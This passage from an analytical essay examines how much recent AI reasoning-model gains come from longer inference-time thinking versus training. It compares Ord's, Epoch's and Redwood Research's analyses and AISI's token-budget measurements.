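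Tillman believes that o1 and R1 gained little from chains longer than those in their training, and that laboratories have begun to master this kind of extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains. This fits AISI's account, in which models used to level off early and now keep improving. Outsiders can't check Tillman's claim directly because they don't know how much compute per task the developers used in training. Training on longer tasks would produce the same rising curves without any extrapolation.

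The distinction also separates learned reasoning from programmed search. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in its training games, but in its minute per move against Stockfish it could search about 4.8 million positions, 6,000 times as many. It could use the extra time because its search followed fixed code that works the same way for 800 simulations and for millions. A reasoning model has to learn how to use its tokens, and a habit that works over 10,000 tokens may fail over 10 million, when the model must also remember what it has already tried. Brown's game programs got the ability to use longer searches from their designers, while language models have to acquire it in training or through aids such as summaries and teams of agents.

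### How much recent progress comes from spending more

Longer thinking, like a larger search in Hex, adds to the cost of every use, whereas training is paid for only once. If recent gains came mostly from longer thinking, AI systems would be getting better but also more expensive to use. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to measure how much of the gains came from longer thinking, using Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7. He assumed it was built on the company's previous release, Sonnet 3.5, and used that as the base model for comparison.

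He plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the number of tokens per answer. The reasoning model's points fell on a straight line, and the base model's point lay a little below it. The vertical gap at equal length is the gain from reinforcement learning alone. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
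|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's. At that slope, the 6 points gained from training equal the gain from only about doubling the answer's length.

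Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI had earlier used the same data to attribute about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. They credited training with the difference between the base model and the reasoning model with its thinking switched off. But even then, the reasoning model's answers were about twice as long as the base model's, so part of that difference came from length. Ord's correction for this is sound, although he studied only one pair of models and acknowledged that a straight line overstates the effect near 0% or 100%.

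Ho and Berg wanted to know how large an algorithmic improvement reasoning was. Researchers usually express such an improvement as the extra training compute that would give the same gain. The answer depends heavily on how much of the gain is credited to training and how much to longer answers. Suppose that ten times as much ordinary training compute would add 17 points on MATH (an invented figure). The whole 34-point gain would then be equivalent to a 100-fold increase in training compute, half of it to a 10-fold increase, and the 6 points that Ord credits to training to only about a 2-fold increase. Anyone who cites a multiplier for reasoning therefore needs to say whether it accounts for the compute used to generate the longer answers.

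*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, disputes the wider conclusion. Redwood argues that models now complete longer tasks, and a longer task needs more tokens just as it needs more hours from a person. Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $1 where a person would charge $100, and its successor does a ten-hour task for $10 where a person would charge $1,000. The model's cost has risen tenfold but is still 1% of the human cost. Redwood calls this inference scaling only if the model's cost rises as a share of the human cost, because only then does the gain use up the limited gap between the two. It suspects that most progress in 2025 did not come from inference scaling, though it thinks the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably did.

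Redwood illustrates its argument with invented data, and says so. The argument doesn't rebut Ord's result on MATH, where both models answered the same questions and the extra tokens didn't go to larger tasks. But Ord's result comes from short exam questions, and a thirtyfold increase in the cost of answering one may still leave it far cheaper than asking a person. Both claims can be true, and the dispute is about what has happened on long tasks.

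AISI's data on this are mixed. It found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, as Redwood's argument requires. But AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, which is about 1,000 times the tokens for 60 times the work. If the rule of thumb is closer to the truth, longer tasks cost more relative to human labour. In AISI's measurements at different budgets, each doubling of tokens also lengthened the tasks agents could complete by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2. These figures come from spending caps, not average spending. A commenter on Redwood's post suggested checking whether the cost of running models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they complete.

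### Tasks without a checkable answer

Nearly all these curves come from mathematics, code or questions with a known answer, which leaves open whether longer thinking helps on other tasks. Brown cites Deep Research, OpenAI's report-writing product, as an "existence proof" that it can. He also told Latent Space that if people couldn't tell two outputs apart, further improvement wouldn't matter much.

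That last remark holds for style but not for facts. A reader may find two reports equally convincing even though one gets a drug's dose wrong, an error that matters a great deal. As an existence proof, the popularity of Deep Research suggests that a model trained mostly on checkable problems can write useful reports. To support the case for test-time compute, the reports would also have to improve as the model works longer, and Brown offered no measurement of that.

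HealthBench comes closest to testing whether Brown's claim extends to every kind of work. A model answers health questions, and a grader marks the answers against criteria written by doctors. In AISI's experiments, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI concludes that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. This counts against extending Brown's claim that far.

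The HealthBench result doesn't settle the matter for Deep Research. A reply to one health question is short, and the models had no tools, whereas a research report can improve with every additional source the system reads. Many statements in a report can also be checked against a source, even if the report as a whole can't. The HealthBench scores came from GPT-4o-mini, a small and by then old model that may not have recognised better answers. In a fairer test, specialists would rate reports produced at one, ten and a hundred times the compute without knowing the budgets, and would count factual errors separately from overall quality.

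### Training, base model and thinking time

Successive models differ in several ways at once, such as a better pre-trained base, added reinforcement learning and longer thinking, and each change affects how much the others help. McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, software and budgets, so the models' curves are comparable. But they can't say why the newer models' curves are higher, because they had no access to versions that differ in only one respect.

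Even for a single pair of models, the split between training and thinking time depends on how much the base model would improve with more tokens, a measurement Ord didn't have. On MATH, the reasoning model beat the base model by 6 points at equal length and by 34 points with 30 times the tokens. Suppose the base model would gain only 2 points from 30 times its usual tokens because it can't use them effectively. Adding thinking time first and training second then credits training with 32 of the 34 points, or 94%. Adding training first credits it with 6, or 18%. Both calculations are correct, because most of the gain appears only when training and thinking time are combined. If the base model could instead gain 15 points by voting over 30 short answers, the 94% would fall to 56%.

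R1-Zero allows a cleaner experiment because DeepSeek has published both it and the base model it was trained from. Researchers could give both models the same number of tokens, using whichever method works best for the base model, such as voting among several answers, and repeat the comparison at several token budgets. The performance gap at each budget would measure what reinforcement learning added.
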